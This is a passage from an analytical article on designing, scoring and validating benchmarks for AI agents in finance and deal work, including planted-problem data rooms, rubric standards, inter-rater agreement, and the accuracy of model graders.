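An agent that makes only one of these mistakes still finds a price that Pinecrest can afford. With the right earnings and the early date, the price is $52.1 million, below the limit of $53.9 million. With the wrong earnings and the April date, the price is $50.8 million, just below the limit of $50.9 million. An agent that makes both mistakes calculates a price of $52.1 million and a limit of $50.9 million, so it would tell the committee that there is no acceptable price.

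The reference answer is to offer $50.803 million in cash and nothing for Quarrie. The rubric accepts prices from $50.80 million to $50.81 million, and the only alternative it lists as justifiable is $1,000 higher. That precision is reasonable for the lowest all-cash price that satisfies the Hale group, because the documents contain every rule needed to calculate it. Treating that price as the only right answer to what to offer is harder to defend.

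The sellers might refuse. The two Quarrie parts need a shared approval, which has a 95% chance of being granted, and then each part has a 90% chance of passing its own field trial. The probability that both go into production is 95% × 90% × 90% = 76.95%. Declan's request is worth $50.5 million plus 76.95% of $3 million, or $52.8 million, about $2 million more than the reference offer. A negotiator could sensibly propose $51.5 million to make agreement more likely and still be far below the limit. Another might argue that closing earlier is worth part of the $1.25 million, since a rival bidder could appear before April.

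Pinecrest's framework also determines how to treat Quarrie in the valuation. Counted together, the parts have a 76.95% chance, which is below the framework's 80% threshold, so they add nothing to sustainable EBITDA. Each part has an 85.5% chance on its own and would clear the threshold. A buyer with a different rule for counting the parts would therefore get a different limit from the same facts.

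Pinecrest's house rules make it possible to mark the task, and following a firm's rules is part of an analyst's work. But a test author who wants to include the negotiation should mark the minimum and the recommended price separately. The agent should find the minimum of $50.803 million to within a rounding error. Any recommended price up to $53.877 million can then earn the judgment points if the agent explains what the extra money is for.

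### Invented companies with planted problems

A test writer who invents a company knows which problems are in its documents, having put them there. The invented data room contains nothing confidential, so others can share it and use it for training, and it can be as large as a real one.

Harvey, a company that makes legal AI, has built several such rooms. *Extending Legal Agent Bench to M&A Due Diligence* (Pereyra, 2026) describes one for a fictional company, Sentinel Cloud Security. The deal loosely follows Google's $32 billion purchase of the security company Wiz in industry, size and type. The room has more than 3,500 documents and about 45 million tokens (the words and word fragments that models read), many times what a model can read at once.

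Some of the planted problems are in a single document, such as a contract that lets an important customer leave if the company changes hands. Others are gaps, such as offices with no lease or proof of ownership. The hardest require several documents. For example, Sentinel takes a risky view of open-source licenses that could force it to publish some of its own code, which a reader can discover only by combining lawyers' memos with technical specifications. The agent writes a due diligence memo, and a rubric lists the finding and recommendation expected for each planted problem.

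In August 2026 Harvey published first results on these rooms, in a preview of its model, Tenet. The largest task required going through up to 80 million tokens. No standard model or coding agent met more than 43.8% of the criteria. Harvey then ran an open model, GLM-5.2, in a setup where a lead agent searches the room with code and hands documents to sub-agents. The model scored 46.1%. Training it on its own more thorough runs in that setup raised the score to 60.1%, mainly because it delegated more of the reading.

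Much of the original shortfall came from documents that no agent had read properly, and more thorough searching fixed part of it. It is unclear whether the trained model would do as well on a real deal, because the same company designed the planted problems and trained the model to find them.

An invented data room also makes it easy to measure how much having to search affects results. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (Sánchez, 2026) uses a room of fictional credit memos, committee minutes and market notices, along with 41 questions. Six leading models answered the questions twice, once with only the documents containing the answer and once with the whole room. With the whole room, their accuracy fell by 4 to 18 percentage points, and the cost of each correct answer rose by 1.6 to 7 times. Every model still answered at least 92% of the questions designed to need two look-ups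 correctly, but accuracy ranged from 38% to 71% on those designed to need five.

A test built on invented facts can still have errors in its answer key. Sánchez found that two of the 41 questions contradicted their own source documents. Accidental contradictions are much harder to rule out in a data room with 3,500 documents. The author can also plant only problems they have thought of, and the most expensive surprises in real deals may be ones that nobody had on a checklist.

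Test authors can also combine real and invented material. Colombo and colleagues suggest creating training tasks by inserting known errors into data rooms that lawyers have already checked. The same method would work for a test. An author could delete one board approval and change one date, leave the rest of the messy files as they are, and know exactly what a careful reader should find. The task set *finance-data* puts real listed companies in a fictional deal, in which the life sciences group Danaher explores buying Illumina, a maker of gene-sequencing machines. The business background is realistic and checkable, but a model may already have learned a lot about both companies in training. One grading criterion requires a forecast net income of exactly $921 million, which is fair only if the task specifies every assumption behind the forecast.

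### Counting the problems a model finds

Suppose an author plants 40 problems in an invented data room. A model raises 60 flags, and 30 of them match planted problems. Recall, the share of planted problems that the model found, is 30 ÷ 40 = 75%. Precision is the share of flags that point to a real problem, and the answer key alone is not enough to calculate it. Precision is 30 ÷ 60 = 50% if the other 30 flags are all false alarms, but 100% if they all point to real problems that the author created by accident.

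Someone has to read the 30 unmatched flags. Suppose two lawyers do, and agree that 12 are real problems and 18 are not. Precision is then 42 ÷ 60 = 70%. Recall also changes, to 42 ÷ 52 = 81%, because there are now 52 known problems. That recall figure is probably too high, since the 12 extra problems are known only because the model found them, and there may be others that it missed.

A separate search can give a rough estimate of the number of unplanted problems. Suppose another lawyer reads the room without seeing the model's flags and finds 10 unplanted problems, six of which the model also found. This suggests that the model's 12 are about 60% of all the unplanted problems, which would put the total at 20. The room would then hold 60 problems in all, and the model's recall would be 42 ÷ 60 = 70%. This estimate assumes that the problems the lawyer found were no easier for the model than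 the rest. If both tend to find the obvious problems, the true number is higher and the recall lower.

A rubric that lists only planted problems rewards a model for raising more flags, because it doesn't penalize false alarms. In results such as Harvey's, where training made the model more thorough, a higher score on planted problems could come with many more false alarms, each of which a lawyer would have to check. The test's author should report the number of flags and have experts judge at least a sample of those that match no planted problem.

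Recall also treats every problem as equally important. Suppose two of the 40 planted problems would each cost the buyer $20 million, and the other 38 would cost $1 million each, for a total of $78 million. Two models both find 30 problems:

| | Large problems found | Small problems found | Recall by number | Recall by money |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0 | 30 | 75% | $30 million of $78 million, or 38% |
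| Model B | 2 | 28 | 75% | $68 million of $78 million, or 87% |

Model A missed $48 million of problems, and model B missed $10 million. A buyer would much prefer model B, although both models get the same score on the usual measure.

The amounts are partly a matter of judgment. If a customer may cancel a contract that would bring in $16 million of profit, the expected loss is $4 million at a 25% chance of cancellation and $8 million at 50%. The documents rarely show which probability is right. A test writer can calculate the scores under both assumptions and check whether a different model comes out ahead. Some problems have no sensible price, such as a missing consent that the deal needs to close. As Pereyra points out, the same change-of-control clause in a million-dollar contract may end one deal and be a nuisance in another, so the weights have to be set for each deal.

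### Why CorpFin stopped at 73%

Tests on deal documents can also stop being useful long before models reach 100%. Vals AI's *CorpFin* asks about credit agreements, the contracts under which banks lend to large companies. These often run to more than 200 pages, and the private test set has 858 questions on 43 of them. Each model answers the questions under three conditions: with only the pages needed, with about 80 pages that include the answer, and with as much of the agreement as it can take in. By August 12, 2026, Claude Opus 5 had the best score, 73.19%, and Vals AI had stopped testing new models because it considered the benchmark saturated.

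Saturation usually means that models get nearly everything right, but here the best model still lost more than a quarter of the marks. Some of the lost marks were evidently due to errors that a better model could avoid, since Claude Opus 5 scored 6.5 points more than Claude Opus 4.8.

The grading method may also have lowered models' scores. Some questions call for an opinion, such as "Are there any unusual terms used to define or adjust EBITDA?", and two loan specialists could disagree about what is unusual. A hedged answer may be the most accurate reply to such a question, but according to an earlier description by Vals AI, the grading counted hedged answers and refusals as wrong.

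The same model's score has also changed over time. In February 2025, Vals AI's *CorpFin (v2) Benchmark* listed DeepSeek R1 first with 63.1%, but the final table gives it 54.12%. That nine-point drop is as large as the gap between first and fortieth place in the final table. Vals AI replaced the model that grades answers in November 2025, which may explain the drop, though a rerun or changes to the test could also have contributed.

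CorpFin scores also don't closely follow the models' general ability. Inkling Small came sixth on CorpFin with 69.62%, ahead of GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, but last of 22 on DeepFinance with 10.9%. Some difference is natural because reading one contract is a much narrower task than working through a deal, but a good test of contract reading should separate strong models from weak ones better than CorpFin does.

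Errors in answer keys can easily be common enough to matter, as Tang and colleagues found in older finance datasets. *Can AI Agents Answer Your Data Questions?* (2026) cites answer-key error rates of 52.8% and 62.8% for two benchmarks on querying databases. Neither rate can be applied to CorpFin, but a rate well below both would be enough to produce a ceiling near 73%. The ceiling most likely comes from a mixture of model errors, reference answers that are wrong or too narrow, and questions with no single answer.

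A test's author could estimate how many points the best model loses to its own errors, to errors in the answer key and to real disagreement. Two lawyers would answer a sample of 100 questions that the model failed, without seeing the key or the model's response. Suppose they both agree with the key on 50, both reject it on 30, and disagree with each other on 20. Of the 27 points that Claude Opus 5 lost, about 13 would then be due to the model's errors, 8 to errors in the key and 5 to real disagreement. A perfect reader would score only about 87% on the existing key, and the disputed questions would need a different kind of answer.

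## Deciding what counts as a sound judgment

After writing the tasks, their author has to choose a standard for judging answers, because the same memo can pass under one standard and fail under another. The standard could be one reference answer, a range of answers, the steps that experts took, criteria that graders apply consistently, or the rules of the institution that will use the model. The author can also record how experts disagree and score each answer under more than one view.

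### One answer or several

Answers are easiest to mark against a single reference answer. For *FinDeepResearch* (2025), a benchmark of company research reports, financial experts first corrected errors in each reference report section by section, then checked the whole report for consistency. Such checks catch wrong figures but don't show whether a different report could have been just as good.

A range of acceptable answers suits questions that depend on uncertain inputs. The judge in the Dell appraisal thought two forecasts were realistic, and they gave values of $16.43 and $18.81 a share, so a test author could accept anything in between. But an answer of $17.00 would then pass even if the model had used an absurd forecast and made an arithmetic error that offset it. The width of the range is also hard to set. If professionals typically differ by about half, as they did in Kahneman's noise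 audit, a range that includes most of their answers will include many mistakes.

The rubric's author can instead list several accepted values, each tied to the assumption behind it. *FinAutoRubric* (Lee, Yun and colleagues, 2026) does this in a system that writes rubrics automatically. An answer passes if it reaches the accepted value for the assumption it makes, but not if it gives the value for a different assumption.

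One of their test questions asks for the "simple average" share of capital spending that the restaurant chain Texas Roadhouse devoted to its Bubba's 33 brand over five quarters. The five quarterly percentages average 11.8%. Dividing the brand's total spending by the company's total gives 11.4%, because quarters with more spending count for more. The system accepted only 11.8%, on the ground that this is what "simple average" means, and an answer of 11.4% can earn at most 20 of the 100 points. That is a fair reading of the question, but if it had asked only for "the average share", the key should have included both values.

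### The steps experts took

Many investment questions don't have a numerical answer. One example is how the betting company DraftKings should account for prediction markets when it forecasts revenue. For such questions, *Hedge-Bench* (Cho, Huang and colleagues, 2026) defines a good answer by what professional analysts did with the same topic.

Trata, the company behind the benchmark, connects two hedge fund analysts by phone to discuss a listed company they both know. Trata records and transcribes the calls, and the analysts, who stay anonymous, use them in their own research. A language model then drafts the rubric. Trata created 5,112 tasks in nine months and selected 102 for the benchmark, partly because they were difficult. The scores therefore don't show how models would do on a typical call.

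The agent receives a topic, a list of themes, and a folder of filings, earnings calls and news that ends at the date of the call. It must take a position, address the strongest evidence against that position, and cite a file for every claim. A typical task has three or four themes, each with several "moves", the specific points that an answer should make. In a task on the satellite company Iridium, one theme is the advantage that its L-band radio frequencies give it with military customers. One move is to point out that L-band signals get through storms, heavy cloud and dense foliage.

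A model grader first checks the answer's factual claims against the cited files and then looks for the moves. A move that rests on an invented fact earns nothing. If a theme has n moves, the answer covers it by making at least

max(1, min(n − 1, 3))

of them, which means two out of three, three out of four, or three out of five. The score for the whole task depends on how many themes the answer covers:

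| Themes covered | Score |
|---|---|
| All, and the answer reconciles conflicting evidence | 4 |
| All, without reconciling it | 3 |
| At least two, but not all | 2 |
| One | 1 |
| None | 0 |

The rule favors breadth over the total number of moves. Suppose a task has four themes with five moves each. An answer that makes three moves on every theme has 12 of the 20 and can score 4. An answer that makes five, five, four and two moves has 16, but it scores 2 because two moves are too few for the last theme.

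Cho and colleagues ran eight models eight times on each task. Claude Sonnet 4.6 did best, with perfect scores on just under 16% of its attempts and an average score of 1.92. Claude Fable 5 took the lead later that month with 22%, according to a post by Trata on Backlist's *@trytrata* (2026).

### Does accuracy mean matching the experts?

Cho and colleagues argue that when a question has no self-evident answer, accuracy should mean doing what experts would do with the same material. Wrong judgments in finance cost a lot of money, so they expect professionals to rely on agents only once the agents reason as professionals do. They also point out that two analysts debating a company check each other's work. Outside reviewers of the tasks largely agreed with the analysts about which questions mattered and disagreed mostly about the answers.

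That last finding supports testing whether an agent raises the right questions. But many of the rubric items require a particular answer. The Iridium rubric, for example, requires the agent to contrast Iridium's reliability with the vulnerability of high-frequency broadband. An analyst who believes that the broadband companies have largely solved this problem would have to argue the opposite to earn the point.

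The rubric also gives no credit for good ideas that the analysts didn't have. One Claude Opus answer connected the physics of L-band to the regulations that reserve it for certain uses, and argued that together they would protect Iridium for 10 to 15 years. Cho and colleagues cite this as an example of reasoning that independent reviewers found new and worth considering. They defend the scoring by saying it doesn't penalize such reasoning, but an agent that puts its effort into such reasoning will score lower than one that covers the expected points.

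The models' ranking is another reason for doubt. Claude Sonnet 4.6 is older and smaller than Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8, yet it averaged 1.92, compared with their 1.84 and 1.62. Its lead over Opus 4.7 is within the margin of error. The 11 tasks Opus 4.8 failed probably don't explain its low score, because it also trailed Opus 4.7 on all six topics in averages that exclude tasks without a valid attempt.

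Sonnet may have led because it made more points, and extra points lowered a score only if they rested on invented facts. It made 67% of the required moves before the grader checked for such facts, more than any other model, and 55% afterward. In 89% of its attempts, Sonnet made at least one claim that the files didn't support, compared with 37% for GPT-5.5, which averaged 1.68, so an investment committee could reasonably prefer GPT-5.5's memos.

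The rubrics may not even match what the experts said. The language model that drafts them has to check that the documents support each move, but it doesn't have to check that the analysts made it. Cho and colleagues acknowledge this and plan to link every move to a passage in the transcript.

A direct test of the premise would be to have a second pair of analysts discuss the same topic and grade their conversation against the first pair's rubric. Sonnet's 55% would be close to professional work if the second pair made 60% of the moves, but far behind if they made 90%. Cho and colleagues accept that another pair could produce a different rubric, but they report no such comparison. The comparison would be especially useful for questions about risk, where the models scored lowest, because experts may also match each other least there.

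### Criteria by consensus

Test authors can also look for agreement across many graders or many pieces of work. *FinResearchBench II* (Luan, Sun and colleagues, 2026) started with 104 questions from users of a Chinese financial research service, such as which of two medical companies was the better investment. Ten AI research products answered each question, and language models turned the 1,040 reports into 14,450 yes-or-no criteria.

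Three models (GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3 Pro) then applied each criterion to all ten reports on its question. Luan and colleagues kept a criterion only if the three agreed on every report, which left 3,687. They also dropped criteria that all ten reports passed or all ten failed, because these can't separate one product from another, leaving 2,600. Kimi met the most of these (58.6%) and Perplexity the fewest (22.2%).

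This method is cheap and repeatable. Luan and colleagues compared the models' marks with those of three financial analysts on 4,052 items. Two analysts gave the same mark 81% of the time on average, while an analyst and a model did so 85% of the time. But the analysts disagreed with each other on 569 of the 3,436 items where the models were unanimous, or about one in six.

Consensus also favors criteria that are easy to check. When one model marked the same reports three times, its marks varied on 10% of the criteria about insight but only 7% of those about following instructions. Requiring unanimity on ten reports will therefore probably remove more of the criteria about insight. And because the criteria come from the products' own reports, a point missing from all ten is unlikely to enter the rubric. Luan and colleagues call the surviving criteria "gold", by which they mean reproducible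 and informative, not proven correct.

*FinProBench* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) instead looked for consensus in professionals' work. The researchers collected 1,723 documents from 57 occupations in China's financial industry, including stock analysts, credit raters and actuaries. A language model extracted quality standards from the documents, and the researchers kept only those that appeared in at least 60% of the documents analyzed for an occupation. This can capture rules that professionals follow without stating them, such as including a section on risks in a broker's report.

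Using real documents to write rubrics improved coverage most for specialized occupations. The researchers set aside some documents, extracted standards from them, and checked what share of these standards each rubric covered. For specialized occupations, rubrics based on professional work covered 99%, while rubrics that a model wrote from the task prompt alone covered 78%. For conventional occupations, the figures were 91% and 89%.

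FinProBench also has a human score, which most benchmarks in this field lack. For each of 20 tasks, model graders marked a real professional's document against criteria drawn from other documents of the same type. The professionals averaged 73.7 points out of 100, and three AI agents averaged between 69.6 and 70.3, a difference within the margin of error. Without the human score, a reader might think the agents fell 30 points short of professional work.

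However, the 60% rule measures what is customary. A report that leaves out a boilerplate list of risks loses points, while a careful method that only a tenth of analysts use earns no points. Nobody who does these jobs reviewed the rubrics, so it is unknown whether professionals would accept them.

### An institution's own standard

Two firms can use different standards without either being wrong. In the Corliss task, for example, Pinecrest's 80% threshold changed the maximum it could pay. A firm choosing a model for its own use has good reason to grade the model against the firm's own rules.

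Lee and colleagues designed FinAutoRubric so a firm can write down its rules once and apply them to many questions. Experts wrote ten principles, one of which calls for the strongest alternative view when uncertainty affects a judgment. Models used the principles to draft criteria for 200 common tasks, such as a credit report on a borrower, and experts screened the drafts. For each new question, one model looks up the expected values in sources from before the information date. A model from another company then reopens every source and redoes the calculations.

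The rubric gives the expected value for any fact that a document or calculation settles. For judgments with more than one well-supported conclusion, it accepts any of them and divides the points among the conclusion, the evidence and the reasoning. All six models that Lee and colleagues tested scored highest on the judgment criteria. GPT-6 Astra, for example, earned 86.5% of the points on these and 68.6% on factual criteria. A criterion that accepts many conclusions is easier to meet, so the higher scores don't show that the models are better at making judgments than at looking things up.

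An automated standard can also be based on the wrong reading of a question. One question about the restaurant chain Chipotle assumed an increase in new store openings. The system identified two possible readings and chose to apply the increase to all stores open at year-end. The second model checked that the rubric matched this reading, but not whether the reading was right. An answer that used all the stores scored 55 points, and one that correctly used new openings scored zero.

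Lee and colleagues ran the system with only one set of principles, so they have not shown that two firms with different rules would get rubrics that reflect the difference. Marking against a firm's own rules also can't reveal that the rules are bad, and a firm with poor rules will pick the model that follows them best.

### Measuring how far reviewers agree

The share of items on which two reviewers give the same mark can be misleading. If both pass nearly everything, they will agree most of the time even if they mark at random. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

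kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more than chance would produce.

Suppose two reviewers mark the same 200 answers and agree on 170, or 85%. If each passes 80% of the answers, chance agreement is 80% × 80% + 20% × 20% = 68%, and kappa is (85 − 68) ÷ (100 − 68) = 0.53. If each passes half, chance agreement is 50%, and kappa is (85 − 50) ÷ (100 − 50) = 0.70.

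| | Each passes 80% | Each passes 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Both pass | 145 | 85 |
| Both fail | 25 | 85 |
| They disagree | 30 | 30 |
| Kappa | 0.53 | 0.70 |

The lower figure reflects a real weakness. In the first case, at least one reviewer failed 55 of the answers, but the reviewers agreed on only 25 of these. In the second case, they agreed on 85 out of 115.

The analysts in FinResearchBench II agreed 81% of the time, which corresponds to an average kappa of 0.62. That is below the minimum of 0.75 that Wang, Zhou and colleagues require before they use a rubric. Such a strict threshold gives reliable marks, but it may remove the criteria on which experts really differ.

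Kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, can fall almost to zero when one answer dominates. Lee and colleagues asked three in-house analysts to compare two rubrics for each of 45 questions, one written by a benchmark's experts and one generated by FinAutoRubric, without telling them which was which. The analysts preferred the automatic rubric in 79% of their judgments. Pairs of analysts agreed on 67% of the questions on average, but chance alone would produce about 66% agreement, so a version of kappa for three or more reviewers was only 0.03. Gwet's AC1, which estimates chance agreement differently, was 0.60.

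*Rubric-Based AES with LLM Ensembles* (2026), a study of how people and models mark answers to economics tasks, notes a similar problem with a related measure. When nearly all the marks are the same, a few disagreements over the rare ones can sharply lower the measured agreement. The study also shows why researchers should report agreement separately for each criterion and task. Human markers agreed very little about the conclusions in one of the four tasks, but in the other three they agreed about conclusions roughly as well as they did on other criteria.

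A grader who always gave ten points less than an expert would still have a correlation of 1 with that expert, so a high correlation doesn't show that two people give the same scores. In the version of *FrontierFinance* with 25 long tasks, the graders' scores had a correlation of 0.965 with the lead expert's. Most of the remaining disagreements were about whether someone else could check and maintain the AI's financial model, and they were rarely about numbers.

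None of these measures shows why people disagree. One of Lee's analysts wanted the rubric to give most of its points to the important results, because a client can't use an answer that stops halfway. Another wanted it to give credit for each step, so that a grader can see where an answer went wrong. More training might not get them to agree, because they want different things from a rubric.

### A disputed criterion: Illumina in China

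In the fictional deal in which Danaher explores buying Illumina, Illumina's revenue from Greater China is falling 30% a year because China has put the company on its "unreliable entity" list. Suppose a valuation rubric includes the criterion "Excludes China from the forecast". One expert supports it because a buyer should not pay for revenue that a government could stop at any time. Another objects that the forecast already includes the decline, so excluding the remaining revenue would leave out money that Illumina will probably receive.

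Some invented numbers show how much depends on this choice. Suppose Illumina's business outside China will produce $900 million of cash next year, growing by 3% a year, and its China business will produce $60 million, falling by 30% a year. With a 9% discount rate and the formula from the Dell case, the business outside China is worth $900 million ÷ (9% − 3%), or $15.0 billion. China adds $60 million ÷ (9% + 30%), or about $0.15 billion.

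| Treatment of China | Value, $ billion |
|---|---|
| Excluded | 15.00 |
| Included, falling by 30% a year | 15.15 |
| Included, with cash steady at $60 million a year | 15.67 |
| Excluded, with the discount rate raised to 9.5% for China risk | 13.85 |

The first two treatments are defensible, and the third might be if there were evidence that China was about to relent. The valuations from these three differ by less than 5%. The fourth treatment is an error, because it removes the Chinese business and then marks down the rest of the company for the same risk. That mistake lowers the valuation by $1.15 billion, more than seven times what the shrinking Chinese business is worth.

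The criterion "Excludes China from the forecast" passes the fourth treatment and fails the second and third. A better criterion would require the answer to state how it treats China, give a reason that fits the documents, and count the risk only once. The author can still record which treatment each expert prefers.

### Keeping disagreement in the answer key

A test author can preserve disagreements like this one by taking the following steps.

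1. **Get independent answers first.** Several qualified people do the task alone, before they see a draft key or each other's work. Each records a conclusion, the main assumptions, and the range of answers they would accept from a colleague. The number of people matters. If a quarter of the profession rejects a criterion, three randomly chosen experts will still all accept it 42% of the time, and five will do so 24% of the time.

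2. **Remove errors and supply missing evidence.** Some disagreements are only mistakes. Lee and colleagues found an expert rubric for the retailer QVC that calculates earnings of $888 million and then divides by $880 million, so no answer can pass every criterion. In the Illumina case, one expert may have missed the page that shows the decline in China. The experts should be free to revise their answers after seeing the evidence, but the author should keep the originals, in case some people later gave way only to end the argument.

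3. **Flag the disputed criteria.** For *PRBench* (2025), a set of expert rubrics in finance and law, an independent expert marked each criterion in the finished rubric "agree" or "disagree". With five experts, the key can store the vote and the reasons, such as "Excludes China: three agree, two disagree". The author should decide how many votes make a criterion settled before seeing any model's score.

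4. **Group the disputed criteria into consistent standards.** An expert who excludes China out of caution may also prefer a lower growth rate. Marking each answer under one complete standard at a time prevents it from collecting points for assumptions that contradict each other.

5. **Report the scores under each standard.** Suppose that the rubric has 20 points, of which 16 are settled and four depend on the treatment of China. Model A excludes China, and model B includes it with the decline:

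| | Settled points (of 16) | Total if the standard excludes China | Total if the standard includes China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 12 | 16 | 12 |
| Model B | 13 | 13 | 17 |

An answer key based on the majority view would put model A three points ahead. It would hide that two of the five experts would put model B five points ahead, and that B did slightly better on the undisputed issues. A cautious lender and a long-term owner could use this table and choose different models.

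The author can mark each expert's original answers in the same way, using a key that leaves out that expert's own votes. If the experts average 15 points out of 20 under the standards they prefer, a model that scores 16 is doing at least as well as they are.

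## Scoring the work and checking the graders

A rubric with 150 criteria produces 150 marks, and the test's author has to decide how to combine them. The same work can look nearly finished under one scoring rule and useless under another. If a model does the marking, the author also needs to know how often it is wrong and whether it tends to be too generous or too strict.

### Turning marks into a score

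Most benchmarks report the weighted share of criteria that the work passes:

score = 100 × weight of the criteria passed ÷ weight of all criteria

Suppose the weights in a rubric add up to 600. A valuation passes every criterion except a critical one, with a weight of 10, that requires subtracting the company's debt. It scores 590 ÷ 600, or 98.3, although it overstates the value of the shares by the full amount of the debt. Raising the weight of that criterion to 50 lowers the score only to 92.2.

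Under an all-or-nothing rule, work must pass every critical criterion, so this valuation would fail. But the rule gets harsher as critical criteria are added. A model with a 98% chance of meeting each of 20 critical criteria will meet all 20 only 67% of the time, if its errors are independent. A third option is to set a passing score, such as 80. That gives a simple pass rate, but the valuation that ignores debt would pass.

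Models give different answers on different attempts, so authors often run each task several times. If each attempt has an independent chance p of passing, then over k attempts:

chance that at least one passes = 1 − (1 − p)^k

chance that all pass = p^k

If p, the chance that a single attempt succeeds, is 16%, then three independent attempts have a 41% chance of producing at least one success and a 0.4% chance of all succeeding. The first figure matters to a user who can quickly tell which attempt is good, and the second matters to a firm that plans to use the output without much checking.

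### BankerToolBench

*BankerToolBench* (Lau, Dücker and colleagues, April 2026) reports results under several of these rules. The researchers consulted 502 current and former investment bankers, of whom 330 answered surveys or gave interviews about what junior bankers do, and 172 wrote and reviewed the benchmark's material. The benchmark has 100 tasks, such as building a spreadsheet model of a merger or preparing a pitch to a client. A task took bankers five hours on average, and up to 21.

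The rubrics have about 150 criteria each, with weights of 1 (nice to have), 3 (minor), 5 (major) and 10 (critical). They cover presentation, consistency between files and disclosure of risks as well as the calculations. Lau and colleagues tested nine models, and GPT-5.4 did best:

| Measure | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|
| Average weighted score | 58.1 |
| Tasks scoring above 80, average of three attempts | 16% |
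| Tasks scoring above 80 on all three attempts | 13% |
| Tasks meeting every critical criterion | 2% |
| Outputs that bankers rated sendable as they stood | 0% |

Most of the work that passed at the threshold of 80 therefore had at least one critical failure. The 13% figure is far above the 0.4% that independent attempts would give, so GPT-5.4 mostly passed the same tasks each time. Running it again would produce passes on few of the others.

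The threshold came from 172 ratings by 21 bankers, who judged how close each output was to something they would send to their boss. Lau and colleagues counted a rating of "needs light edits" or better as acceptable and chose the threshold that best predicted an acceptable rating. Outputs scoring above 80 were 3.35 times as likely to be acceptable as those below. For comparison, a second banker was 3.68 times as likely to accept an output if the first had accepted it than if the first had rejected it.

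Lau and colleagues treat the pass rate as roughly the share of work that is nearly good enough to send, but the ratio alone doesn't establish that. If bankers accepted 5% of the outputs scoring below 80, they accepted only about 17% of those scoring above 80, and five out of six "passes" would still need substantial work. The ratio is probably also somewhat too high, because the researchers measured it on the same ratings they used to choose the threshold.

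The model ranking was less sensitive to such choices. GPT-5.4 stayed first both when Lau and colleagues weighted every criterion equally and when they raised the critical weight to 100, and no model moved by more than one place.

Work can also be useful without being ready to send. In The Decoder's *500 investment bankers review AI outputs and find none ready*, more than half of the bankers said they would use the output as a starting point.

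Newer models have superseded all nine. LLM Stats, a site that collects benchmark results, lists one later run, in which MiniMax M3 scored 0.761. That would be 76.1 on the scale above, 18 points more than GPT-5.4. Some of the gain may come from a different agent setup, and readers can't tell from an average score how many tasks still contain a critical failure. Hahn and colleagues found that current models still fall well short on the longer tasks in DeepFinance.

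### Counting one mistake once

One wrong earnings figure can make an agent fail many criteria, as in DeepFinance. Suppose a buyer will pay eight times EBITDA, borrow four times EBITDA, and pay fees of 2% of the price. The right EBITDA is $100 million, but the agent accepts the seller's figure of $115 million. It also leaves out the fees when it calculates how much equity the buyer must put in.

| $ million | Right answer | Agent's answer | What follows from the agent's own EBITDA |
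|---|---|---|---|
| EBITDA | 100 | 115 | |
| Price | 800 | 920 | 920 |
| Debt | 400 | 460 | 460 |
| Buyer's own money | 416 | 460 | 478.4 |

Suppose the rubric gives a weight of 10 to EBITDA and a weight of 5 to each of twelve figures that depend on it, including the price, the debt and the buyer's own money. If the grader compares every figure with the right answer, the agent fails all thirteen criteria and loses 70 of 600 points, for a score of 88.3. A reader would see thirteen failures, although the agent made only two mistakes.

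The grader can count each mistake once by working out what each later figure should be, given the agent's earlier figures. School examiners do the same when they give marks for correct working after an earlier mistake. The price and the debt then pass, but the buyer's own money fails because it should have been $478.4 million. If the other nine figures follow correctly, the agent loses 10 points for EBITDA and 5 for the fees, and scores 97.5.

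The rubric's author has to record which figures each criterion depends on, and give the grader the formula as well as the value. If the agent has delivered a working spreadsheet, the grader can more quickly type $100 million into the EBITDA cell and see whether the rest comes out right. This fails when the agent has pasted in fixed numbers instead of formulas, as GPT-5.4 did in a BankerToolBench task about a merger between Datadog and PagerDuty, where it scored 22.

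The corrected score is useful for diagnosis, but it should not replace the strict one, because a buyer who relied on this model would overpay by $120 million. An author can report the strict score, the number of separate mistakes, and whether any was critical.

Lau and colleagues looked for root causes differently, by having a language model read the record of each failed attempt and find the earliest step that was clearly wrong. For GPT-5.4, 41% of these first mistakes were faulty code or formulas, 27% were errors of reasoning, 18% came from giving up on a search, and 13% were invented figures. Because the method finds only one mistake per attempt, it would miss the forgotten fees in the example.

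Dependent criteria also make a benchmark look more precise than it is. A hundred tasks with 150 criteria each do not provide 15,000 independent pieces of evidence, so the author should calculate margins of error from the variation between tasks.

### How accurate is a model grader?

BankerToolBench uses an agent running on Gemini 3 Flash as its grader. The agent can open a spreadsheet and inspect its formulas, and it costs about $0.50 per task. To check the grader, two bankers separately marked 1,356 criteria on 13 tasks, and a third settled their disagreements. The grader matched the settled marks 88.2% of the time, with a kappa (agreement beyond chance) of 0.76. The two bankers agreed with each other 84.6% of the time, with a kappa of 0.69.

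That comparison slightly favors the grader, because a settled mark is easier to match than one other person's opinion. The two bankers scored 90.9% and 85.8% against the settled marks, although their own votes had helped decide those marks. The grader seems to be about as reliable as one banker.

Its errors mostly run in one direction. It passed 18.6% of the criteria that the bankers had failed, but failed only 6.7% of those they had passed. If these rates hold for every model, then

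share the grader passes = 93.3% × true share + 18.6% × (100% − true share)

| True share of criteria met | Share the grader passes |
|---|---|
| 30% | 41% |
| 57% | 61% |
| 90% | 86% |

The grader scores weak models too high and very strong ones too low, so a true gap of 60 points appears as 45. It was least reliable at judging whether the work followed instructions, where it passed 40% of the failures. The grader's error rates may also change as models improve, because a better model's remaining mistakes are likely to be harder to spot.

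Small grader error rates do more damage to an all-or-nothing score. Suppose a grader wrongly fails each of 20 critical criteria 6.7% of the time, and its errors are independent. Flawless work will then pass all 20 only about a quarter of the time. Some of the critical failures in BankerToolBench may therefore be the grader's mistakes. An author who uses all-or-nothing scoring should have a person recheck every failed critical criterion, at least in work that fails only one or two.

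### Comparing models with human experts

The April 2026 *FrontierFinance*, which has 25 long tasks, compares models with human experts on ten of them. Experts averaged 77.2%, GPT-5.4 70.9% and Claude Opus 4.6 61.8%. The experts spent an average of 18.3 hours per task, and both models averaged less than one hour.

The experts' lead over GPT-5.4 is less certain than it looks. GPT-5.4 scored higher on three of the ten tasks, and nearly half of the experts' total lead came from one task, about the cloud company Rackspace. A rough 95% confidence interval for the average lead is −2 to 14 points.

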